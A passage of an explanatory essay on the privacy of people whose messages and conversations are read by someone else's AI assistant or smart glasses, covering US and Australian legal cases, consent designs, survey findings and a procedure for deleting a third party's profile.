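Google also argued that everybody had consented. Koh found that its terms had not told Gmail users about the profiling, and people without Gmail accounts had never accepted those terms. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Google argued that these people had consented implicitly by exchanging email with a Gmail user. Koh rejected this argument. EPIC's *Court Rules that Gmail Case Can Go Forward* (2013) reported that she wrote she could not conclude that any party had consented to the reading of email for profiles or advertisements.

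The plaintiffs then failed to get permission to sue as a class. ArentFox Schiff's *That Well-Timed Ad Wasn't Coincidental, Grandma* explains that Koh considered implied consent an "intensely factual question". Some people who wrote to Gmail users may have known about the scanning and others may not have, so the court could not answer the question for all of them together. This is a serious obstacle for Ben, because hardly anyone would sue a technology company on their own over a dinner suggestion.

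Daniel Matera, who did not use Gmail, brought a new case in 2015. The same district court declined to dismiss it in *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016), and the two sides negotiated a settlement. Google offered to scan messages for advertising only after they reached the recipient's inbox. Fortune (2017) reported that Koh rejected this first version, partly because it did not explain the technical change well enough.

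The judge gave final approval to a second settlement in February 2018. According to MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018), it barred Google from processing email for advertising before delivering it. MediaPost's *Google's Settlement Over Gmail Scans Moves Forward* reports that the restriction lasted only three years and that individual users received no damages. No trial decided whether the scanning was illegal.

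The 2013 ruling would help Ben only partly. It suggests that building profiles is not an ordinary part of delivering email, but it concerned messages in transit and profiles of Gmail's own users. The main argument does not apply to an assistant that waits until his email has arrived.

### When software counts as a separate listener

A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so a company can defend itself under Section 631 by arguing that its software is part of Ana's side and not a third party. Wilson Sonsini (2025), another law firm, describes two approaches California courts have taken to this argument. The *extension* approach treats software that only serves its user as the user's tool, like a tape recorder. The *capability* approach treats the company as a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

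A federal court took the capability approach in *Ambriz v. Google* in February 2025. The plaintiffs had phoned other businesses' customer service lines, which used Google's AI software (Goodwin, 2025). Judge Susan Illston took the same approach that August in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). But trial courts don't bind each other, and the question is still open.

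A provider that reserves the right to train on Ana's conversations would probably count as a third party under the capability approach, even if it never trained on them. A provider that cannot access them looks more like the tape recorder. In either case, Section 631 applies only if the assistant intercepts Ben's words in transit.

In a lawsuit over its meeting transcription software, Otter argued that it merely provided a service for the account holder. In August 2026, a judge found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models, so they could argue that it was a third-party eavesdropper (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). The judge also let the federal and Illinois biometric claims continue but dismissed the computer-hacking claims, with permission to amend them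 (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026).

Granola, a competitor, captures sound from the user's own computer, so it doesn't appear as a participant in the meeting. Bleicher and Landis report that it can notify the other people, but only if the user turns notices on. To get around the federal one-party rule, the plaintiff argues that Granola's violations of state privacy law make the purpose of the interception unlawful. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg considers one-party consent a significant obstacle to that claim. Ben would face the same obstacle if Ana used glasses in a one-party state.

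*Thele v. Google* is the case most similar to the example of Ana's mailbox. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had turned on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. In July 2026, the court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could read but had not identified anything it had read. Wen, a lawyer, explains that the court also refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could remove the risk by turning the feature off.

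Ben would find the first requirement even harder to meet, since he can't see what Ana's assistant has read. The second argument wouldn't work against him, because he has no setting that disables Gemini in Ana's account. The plaintiffs in *Thele* are Google's own users, so the court may never address either point for people like him.

The latest reports give this position for the main cases:

| Case | What the software does | Status | Reported by |
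|---|---|---|---|
| *Thele v. Google* | Reads Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed in July 2026; plaintiffs have amended their complaint | Bleicher and Landis |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Transcribes meetings | Main claims continuing since August 2026 | MLex |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Transcribes meetings without a visible bot | Pending in federal court | Bleicher and Landis |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Answers a restaurant's phone | Pending in state court | Bleicher and Landis |

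*Ambriz* is also ongoing. In September 2026, Google filed its reply in support of dismissing the third amended complaint, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

### Whether Ana's terms bind Ben

Amazon wrote the terms for its Alexa speakers to bind everyone who uses the device, including people who never registered it. In *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, Judge Robert Lasnik held that using somebody else's device is not enough to bind a person to those terms. One man was bound by the terms because he had authorised his wife to register the speaker for both of them. But for a woman whose husband had set up their speaker, the judge found that privacy policies "somewhere on the internet" did not prove that she had notice or had consented. Ben has only written to Ana or visited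 her, so he has an even stronger case that he did not consent.

The surviving claims concern recordings Alexa makes accidentally when it mistakes another sound for its wake word. Lasnik had already refused to let the unregistered users sue as a class, so only a few individual claims continue.

His ruling also shows how Ben could lose the argument. By the time the woman sued, she knew about the accidental recordings, but she went on living in a home with the speaker. The judge found that under Washington law she had implicitly consented to any later ones. A company might use the same reasoning if Ana told Ben about her glasses and he stayed for dinner.

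Email senders are in a weaker position, because the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2002 that they implicitly consent to the recording of their messages. Ben knows that email can't work without a stored copy. But agreeing that Ana's computer may keep his email doesn't mean he agrees to let an assistant extract his medical history from it.

California residents have some rights over the profile itself. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger businesses and counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences a business has generated internally. But the right to deletion covers only information the business collected from the person asking. If the provider learned Ben's news from Ana, he might be able to read the entry about his tablets but not have it deleted.

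### The Australian argument about summaries

Australian privacy law is more relaxed about assistants that only summarise, according to James Patto, a Melbourne lawyer. He told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the law's requirements depend mainly on the purpose for which information is used, and that relatively few situations require explicit consent. He argued that mailbox owners who use Gmail's AI Inbox are choosing a feature to manage their own mail, and compared it to a spam filter, which nobody expects to require each sender's consent. This is one lawyer's analysis, not a court ruling. Dana McKay, an academic at RMIT University, told the magazine that senders should have to consent, because some emails contain medical or other confidential information.

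Patto limited his argument to summaries that don't reuse the messages for anything else. He thought consent would matter much more if a company used the messages for something "materially different", such as training its models. He did not discuss lasting profiles, but his argument doesn't seem to cover them either. A summary helps Ana deal with Ben's email, but a profile keeps his health information for occasions unrelated to it, which a spam filter doesn't need to do.

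Australia's privacy regulator similarly treated using AI to infer personal information as collecting it in guidance published in 2024. The Privacy Act generally requires consent to collect sensitive information, such as health data. The Act exempts individuals' household affairs, so the duty to get consent would fall on the provider, if the Act covers it, and not on Ana.

Patto also expects AI features in email to become normal, and the legal meaning of a "reasonable expectation" to change with them. If he is right, Ben could lose some of his protection once enough of his friends use assistants, even if the statute stays the same.

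## Informing the partner and letting them refuse

Ben can't object to a profile he doesn't know about, even if the law gives him rights over it. For his refusal to have any effect, someone has to tell him about the profile and the assistant has to act on his answer. People disagree about whether Ana owes him either of these things.

### Three positions on consent

On the most permissive view, Ana may use Ben's messages as she likes. He chose to write to her, and she needs no permission to copy his messages into a diary. The best argument for this view is that giving senders a veto could harm recipients who need the software. Someone with a poor memory may rely on it to keep track of friends' news. A woman whose former husband harasses her may want an assistant to go through years of his messages and list the threats, and a rule that required his agreement would protect him rather than her.

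Communication privacy management theory supports part of this view. According to the summary in *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people who receive private information become its co-owners, so Ana has a real say in what happens to Ben's news. But co-owners set the limits together, and conflict can follow when one of them shares the information with an outsider. It therefore matters a good deal whether Ana's assistant is more like her diary or more like an outsider.

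A middle position is that Ana should tell Ben and let him object. The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes an executive who has an assistant draft replies to a board member, a lawyer, a school and a friend. It argues that even if the AI company limits what it keeps, one participant has still decided for everyone. Telling the others would take the executive little effort, and the lawyer could then choose to phone instead. Harmless uses could continue, because most people wouldn't bother to object to a better-worded reply. The drawback is that the burden of objecting falls on Ben, who may find it awkward because Ana is a friend.

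The strictest of the three positions is that a lasting profile needs Ben's agreement beforehand. As the Jerusalem Post's piece points out, a searchable message history can expose far more than one screenshot, and a profile adds guesses to that history. Ben also carries much of the risk, while Ana gets most of the help. But if he is asked first, he may say yes only because it is awkward to refuse a friend.

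The dispute between Paul Walsh and Dave Richardson over whether ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages resembles spyware is largely about whose permission counts. Richardson is right that the word is a little too strong, since Ana would have installed the plugin herself. But Walsh's complaint was mainly about the other people in the conversation, who, he told Sataua, "will never be notified". Ana's choice to install the plugin doesn't resolve that complaint. Richardson also saw "significant risk" in the feature, and he and Walsh disagree more about what to call it than about what Ben would know.

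Each position suits a different kind of assistant. Ana doesn't need permission to have software find the message about the tablets, because she could have found it herself. If an assistant reads everything Ben sends in order to draft her replies, she should tell him. An assistant should keep a lasting profile of him only if he agrees first, though people who need a record of threats or abuse should be exempt from this rule.

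### Comparing the designs

A developer could build these positions into an assistant in at least five ways:

| Design | What Ben has to do | What he learns | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement from everyone | Answer a request | That Ana uses an assistant, and what it would keep | Research proposals |
| Visible notice with an objection | Notice it, then speak up | That a device is recording | Recording lights on camera glasses |
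| "Do not profile" mark on a chat | Change a setting in each chat | That the chat is restricted | Partly, in test versions of WhatsApp |
| Recording only speakers who agreed | Register his voice if he agrees | What the device would record | Research proposals |
| User-only profile by default | Nothing | Nothing | Some assistants, in part |

Research systems often skip getting everyone's consent. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an assistant that whispers short hints into the wearer's ear, and assumes that everyone in the conversation has consented. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes a similar system but acknowledges that the people around the wearer did not consent to monitoring and cannot see the profile. It lists their consent among the problems to solve before deployment.

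#### Notices

Camera glasses such as the Ray-Ban Meta have a small light that comes on during recording. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China about such glasses, 293 as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers thought the lights were sufficient. Many said the lights were too small, hard to see in bright places or meaningless to people who didn't know the product. A researcher in a follow-up study pointed out that two millimetres of tape would cover the light.

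A brighter light could show Ben that a camera is on, but not that the glasses have stored a statement about his tablets. It also wouldn't help with text messages, because Ben isn't there to see it. For those, the assistant could at least tell him about its memory by adding a line to the first message it helps Ana write, such as "I use an assistant that remembers what friends tell me. Tell me if you'd rather it didn't."

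*Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026), which tests memory systems for devices that record all day, recommends visible indicators and detailed ways for bystanders to opt out. The opt-out matters as much as the indicator; as one wearer in the follow-up study by Wang and colleagues put it, "I know, but can I stop it?"

#### A mark on the chat

WhatsApp's Restricted Chat is the closest thing to a "do not profile" mark. It had appeared in a test version for Android by September, when Markovic (2026) described it in *WhatsApp Restricted Chat locks a conversation to your primary phone*. Some Android testers began to receive it in October, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out restricted chats on Android beta* (2026), and WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out the Restricted Chat feature on iOS beta* (2026) reported the same for iPhones.

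Ben can switch the setting on for his chat with Ana, and it applies to both of them. Neither can export the chat, use Meta AI in it or open it on a linked device such as a laptop, and WhatsApp stops automatically saving pictures from the chat to their galleries. Ana sees a message in the chat about the restriction on linked devices. The setting is off by default and so far works only in one-to-one chats.

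The restriction on linked devices matters most here, because AI agents and unofficial apps use these devices to read messages. WABetaInfo probably overstates the protection when it concludes that people who restrict a chat can be confident that nobody in it can route the messages through an unofficial tool. In the Reuters tests, Muse read Signal messages from an Android phone's notifications without a linked device, and the same method might work on a restricted WhatsApp chat. Ana can also retype a message, and the setting can't remove anything an assistant has already extracted.

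#### Leaving out people who haven't agreed

An assistant could instead record only people who have agreed. *LLAMAPIE* suggests letting people opt in or out based on the characteristics of their speech. To opt out this way, Ben would have to give the device a sample of his voice so that it could recognise and ignore him. If the device ignores every unfamiliar voice by default, only people who agree have to register. Even then, Ana may reveal what Ben has just told her by replying, "So no wine until January?"

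With a user-only profile, the assistant doesn't try to profile Ben. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable that alerts people when they use words they want to avoid. Its developers plan to isolate the wearer's voice so that only their speech triggers an alert. The Even G2 glasses also store a profile of only the wearer, although the app saves transcripts of what everyone says.

A profile of Ana can still contain information about Ben. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* describes its stored profile as data about the wearer, but the profile includes names and relationships. A developer who promises a user-only profile therefore has to check each entry for information about other people. "Ana likes cooking for friends" would pass this check, but "Ana avoids serving wine to Ben" would fail because it also describes Ben.

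#### Whether other software has to comply

None of the five designs binds other companies' software. If Ben refuses one assistant, Ana can paste his messages into another. Wang and colleagues discuss proposals for badges, gestures and phone signals that mean "do not record", and note that a device can ignore them unless its maker has agreed to comply. Restricted Chat is stronger because it blocks some ways of accessing the messages instead of relying on software makers to comply.

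In the follow-up study, ten researchers or designers and ten glasses users rated 12 designs. One design sends a permission request to the phone of each person in view. The glasses users gave it 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy but 2.6 for convenience. One said that at a tourist site with 100 people around, the moment would be gone before everyone had answered. Others objected to making bystanders gesture or wear a marker, because this shifts the work to the person whose privacy is at risk.

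Participants gave the highest ratings to automatic protection, especially glasses that stop recording in places such as changing rooms. Nobody took part simply as a bystander, so the ratings are better evidence of what designers and wearers would accept than of what Ben would. The designs also address recording rather than profiles, and a location rule would do little to protect a message about tablets that Ben sent from his sofa.

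Ben may soon meet many more such devices. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that annual shipments of glasses with see-through displays will roughly quadruple between 2026 and 2030. Any design that makes him answer each wearer separately would become more tiring every year.

### When there are eight people in the chat

Suppose Ana and seven other people use a group chat to plan a friend's birthday, and her assistant may build profiles only if all seven agree. If each of them agrees with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is

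$$0.7^7 \approx 0.08$$

or 8%. For an even chance of unanimous agreement, each person would have to agree with a probability of about 0.91.

A rule that lets the assistant go ahead unless somebody objects sounds much more permissive. But if everyone who minds speaks up, the result is the same 8%. The two rules differ only in how they treat people who say nothing:

| Rule | What people do | Chance that the assistant may go ahead |
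|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | All seven answer honestly | 8% |
| Everyone must agree | Half of those who would agree never answer | 0.06% |
| Anyone may object | Everyone who minds objects | 8% |
| Anyone may object | Half of those who mind say nothing | 32% |

In the last row, the assistant runs in about a third of groups. In roughly three-quarters of those, at least one person minds but keeps quiet. The probabilities are only illustrative, and people in a real group influence each other, so it is harder to refuse when six friends have already agreed.

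A better rule for a group is to decide person by person. The assistant could then profile an average of 4.9 of the seven people and leave out the rest. This is fairly easy in a text chat because each message has a sender, though the assistant would also have to skip other people's messages that reveal something about a person who refused, such as "Poor you, Ben, still on the tablets?" It is much harder at a dinner table, where a device would have to reliably tell Ben's voice from Carla's to record her and still respect his refusal.

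### What people on the receiving end think

In SocialMind's survey of 60 people, 70.0% wanted insight into the other person's persona, 88.3% said they would talk to somebody who used such an assistant, and 63.3% said they would continue if it might capture their image. Yang and colleagues interpret the reception as generally positive. With 60 respondents, however, the true share for the last question could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 74%. The privacy questions also came at the end of the questionnaire, after respondents had considered what help they would like for themselves. Almost all (91.7%) reported some awkwardness in social situations, so they may have been thinking mostly as future users.

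Willingness to keep talking, even at 88.3%, would not be consent to a stored profile. Ben may talk to Ana because he likes her, or because it would be rude to leave, without wanting her glasses to store details of his medication. Nobody told the respondents what the assistant would keep, for how long, or what it might infer about them, and the published results include no question about a stored profile. Mentioning that their image might be captured reduced the share willing to continue by 25 percentage points. A question that mentioned a lasting record of their health might reduce it further.

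The survey by Wang and colleagues is larger and has a separate group who answered as bystanders. It covered six situations, from a street to a gym. On a seven-point scale, bystanders' concern about privacy averaged 5.07 and wearers' 4.59. The gap was widest at a private party with friends, the situation closest to Ana's dinner, where bystanders scored 0.79 points higher.

Of ten kinds of information or protection, only limits on sharing the data and consent beforehand showed a clear difference between wearers and bystanders across all the situations. Both give the bystander some control, which a notice alone does not. The paper's summary, which describes bystanders as consistently demanding stronger protection than wearers would provide, therefore overstates the disagreement about remedies.

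Between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would respond to the glasses, most commonly by avoiding the camera. Only 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop, depending on the situation, and 31% to 39% would ask for the data to be deleted. Many people who mind would therefore keep quiet, so an assistant that treats silence as agreement would often be wrong. In a work meeting, 35% would accept the recording, compared with 10% to 15% in other situations. Ben might find it particularly hard to refuse if his manager wore the glasses.

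These are predictions about imagined scenes, mostly from people with university degrees. They also concern cameras, which people can avoid by stepping out of view, and Ben can't remove himself from a friend's message history that easily.

Guo and colleagues studied information shared between friends or coworkers. Their 169 American participants imagined being the sender of a message, its recipient or the person it was about, and judged nine versions of it. In one scenario, a woman has left a violent partner and a friend sends news of her to another friend. The vaguest version is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most detailed gives her name, the park where she jogs and the support centre she visits.

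*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same answers to test language models. Across the scenarios, participants accepted 74% of the vague, anonymous versions of the messages and 29% of the detailed ones with names. They were also less willing to accept identifying details when an AI agent sent the message. Ben might similarly accept "doesn't want wine" but refuse "takes new tablets", so a single yes-or-no question about his whole profile would be a poor way to ask for his consent. The researchers chose scenarios that break ordinary privacy norms, so acceptance would probably be higher for everyday news.

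An assistant's predictions of what Ben would allow are still far too unreliable to count as his permission. In the *CIDER* test, GPT-5.4 predicted people's decisions correctly 72% of the time after seeing their answers to six other scenarios, and 62% of the time without them. Guessing would give about 50%. Newer models may do better, but the method also needs a record of Ben's earlier privacy decisions, which is another profile of him.

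Chatbot users care about consent when the data is their own. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 300 American ChatGPT users rated ways of sharing their conversations with organisations. Asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing personal details made sharing more acceptable. Neither the recipient, such as a hospital or a technology company, nor the purpose had a detectable effect. No large study seems to have asked people how they would feel about a friend's assistant keeping a profile of them.

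### Carrying out Ben's refusal

Suppose Ana tells Ben about her assistant and he asks her not to let it keep anything about him. She may not know what it keeps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about the memory of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, and others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. Participants wanted to review, edit and delete memories and to control what the system inferred about them. Ben would need similar controls that work without an account.

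#### Identifying him

The provider should identify Ben using information it already has. If Ana passes on his refusal, she can select him in her contacts, and the assistant needs nothing more from him. If Ben contacts the provider himself, it can send a code to the phone number or email address he uses with Ana to confirm that it's his. It shouldn't ask for a passport, a photograph or a voice sample, because he would then have to give it more information than it had before.

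If Ben refuses through Ana, his refusal covers only her assistant. To apply it to all his contacts, including future users, the provider has to keep something that identifies him. It could store a scrambled version of his phone number and compare it with the scrambled numbers in users' contact lists. The provider should also use a secret key in the scrambling, because without one a computer can quickly try every possible phone number. It should not tell Ben which users had him in their contacts, since that would expose those users.

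#### Deleting the entries and what came from them

The assistant has to record the refusal before it deletes anything, or it may create new entries while it removes the old ones. The procedure could be:

```
record the refusal, so that no new entries about Ben appear
list every entry about Ben and every entry drawn from his messages
for each entry on the list:
    add to the list anything the assistant made from it
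    if it is not about Ben and other evidence supports it:
        rebuild it from that evidence alone
    otherwise:
        delete it, with its older versions
clear drafts, saved suggestions and search indexes that used these entries
```

For example, if the assistant deletes "takes new tablets", it also has to delete "avoids alcohol because of the tablets" and any guess about depression. It can keep "The team dinner is on Friday" if the manager also mentioned it. It should delete "Carla has left hospital" if only Ben reported it, even though the fact is about Carla.

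This works only if each entry links to its source. PGMem and SpeakerMem-R1 keep the original messages and could follow the links, though they would also have to remove the old versions they normally preserve. SocialMind files persona cues by person, so Ben's list is easy to find. But it groups its saved suggestions by situation, not by partner, so clearing them all would be safest. Ana would then have to wait a few seconds while the system wrote new ones.

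Ana's own copies of Ben's messages, from ten years of correspondence, should stay where they are, because he asked only that the assistant forget him.

#### Preventing the entries from returning

Because the messages remain on Ana's phone, an assistant that only deletes entries may recreate them the next time it reads her history. There are several routes back:

| Route | How the tablets return | What prevents it |
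|---|---|---|
| Ben's old messages | The assistant reads them again | Check for a refusal before extracting anything |
| Other people's messages | Carla writes "Ben's still on those tablets" | Check who each entry is about before saving it |
| Ana's own questions | She asks, "What can Ben drink with his tablets?" | Apply the same check to her chats with the assistant |
| Backups | Ana restores an old copy of the memory | Apply all refusals again after a restore |
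| Training | A later model has learned from the messages | Keep partners' messages out of training from the start |

The check on who an entry is about will sometimes fail, because a language model has to recognise that "my brother" in Carla's message means Ben. The record of the refusal should contain only Ben's contact details and the instruction not to profile him, without a reason, because an entry such as "Do not profile: health" would hint at something about his health.

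A developer can test whether the assistant honors a refusal by inventing a contact who refuses to be profiled, then writes "I've gone vegetarian" in one thread. The tester lets the assistant read Ana's history, starts a new thread and asks for a lunch invitation to the contact. The assistant has failed the test if its memory contains an entry about the contact, or if it leaves meat out of the draft only when the contact has sent that message. The tester should repeat the test after restoring a backup, and again with the fact in somebody else's message.

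The refusal also has a drawback for Ben, because Ana's assistant may now suggest red wine. The provider could let him write his own entry, such as "No wine until January, please", which the assistant would delete at the start of January. Ana could then plan the dinner without the assistant storing anything about his tablets.
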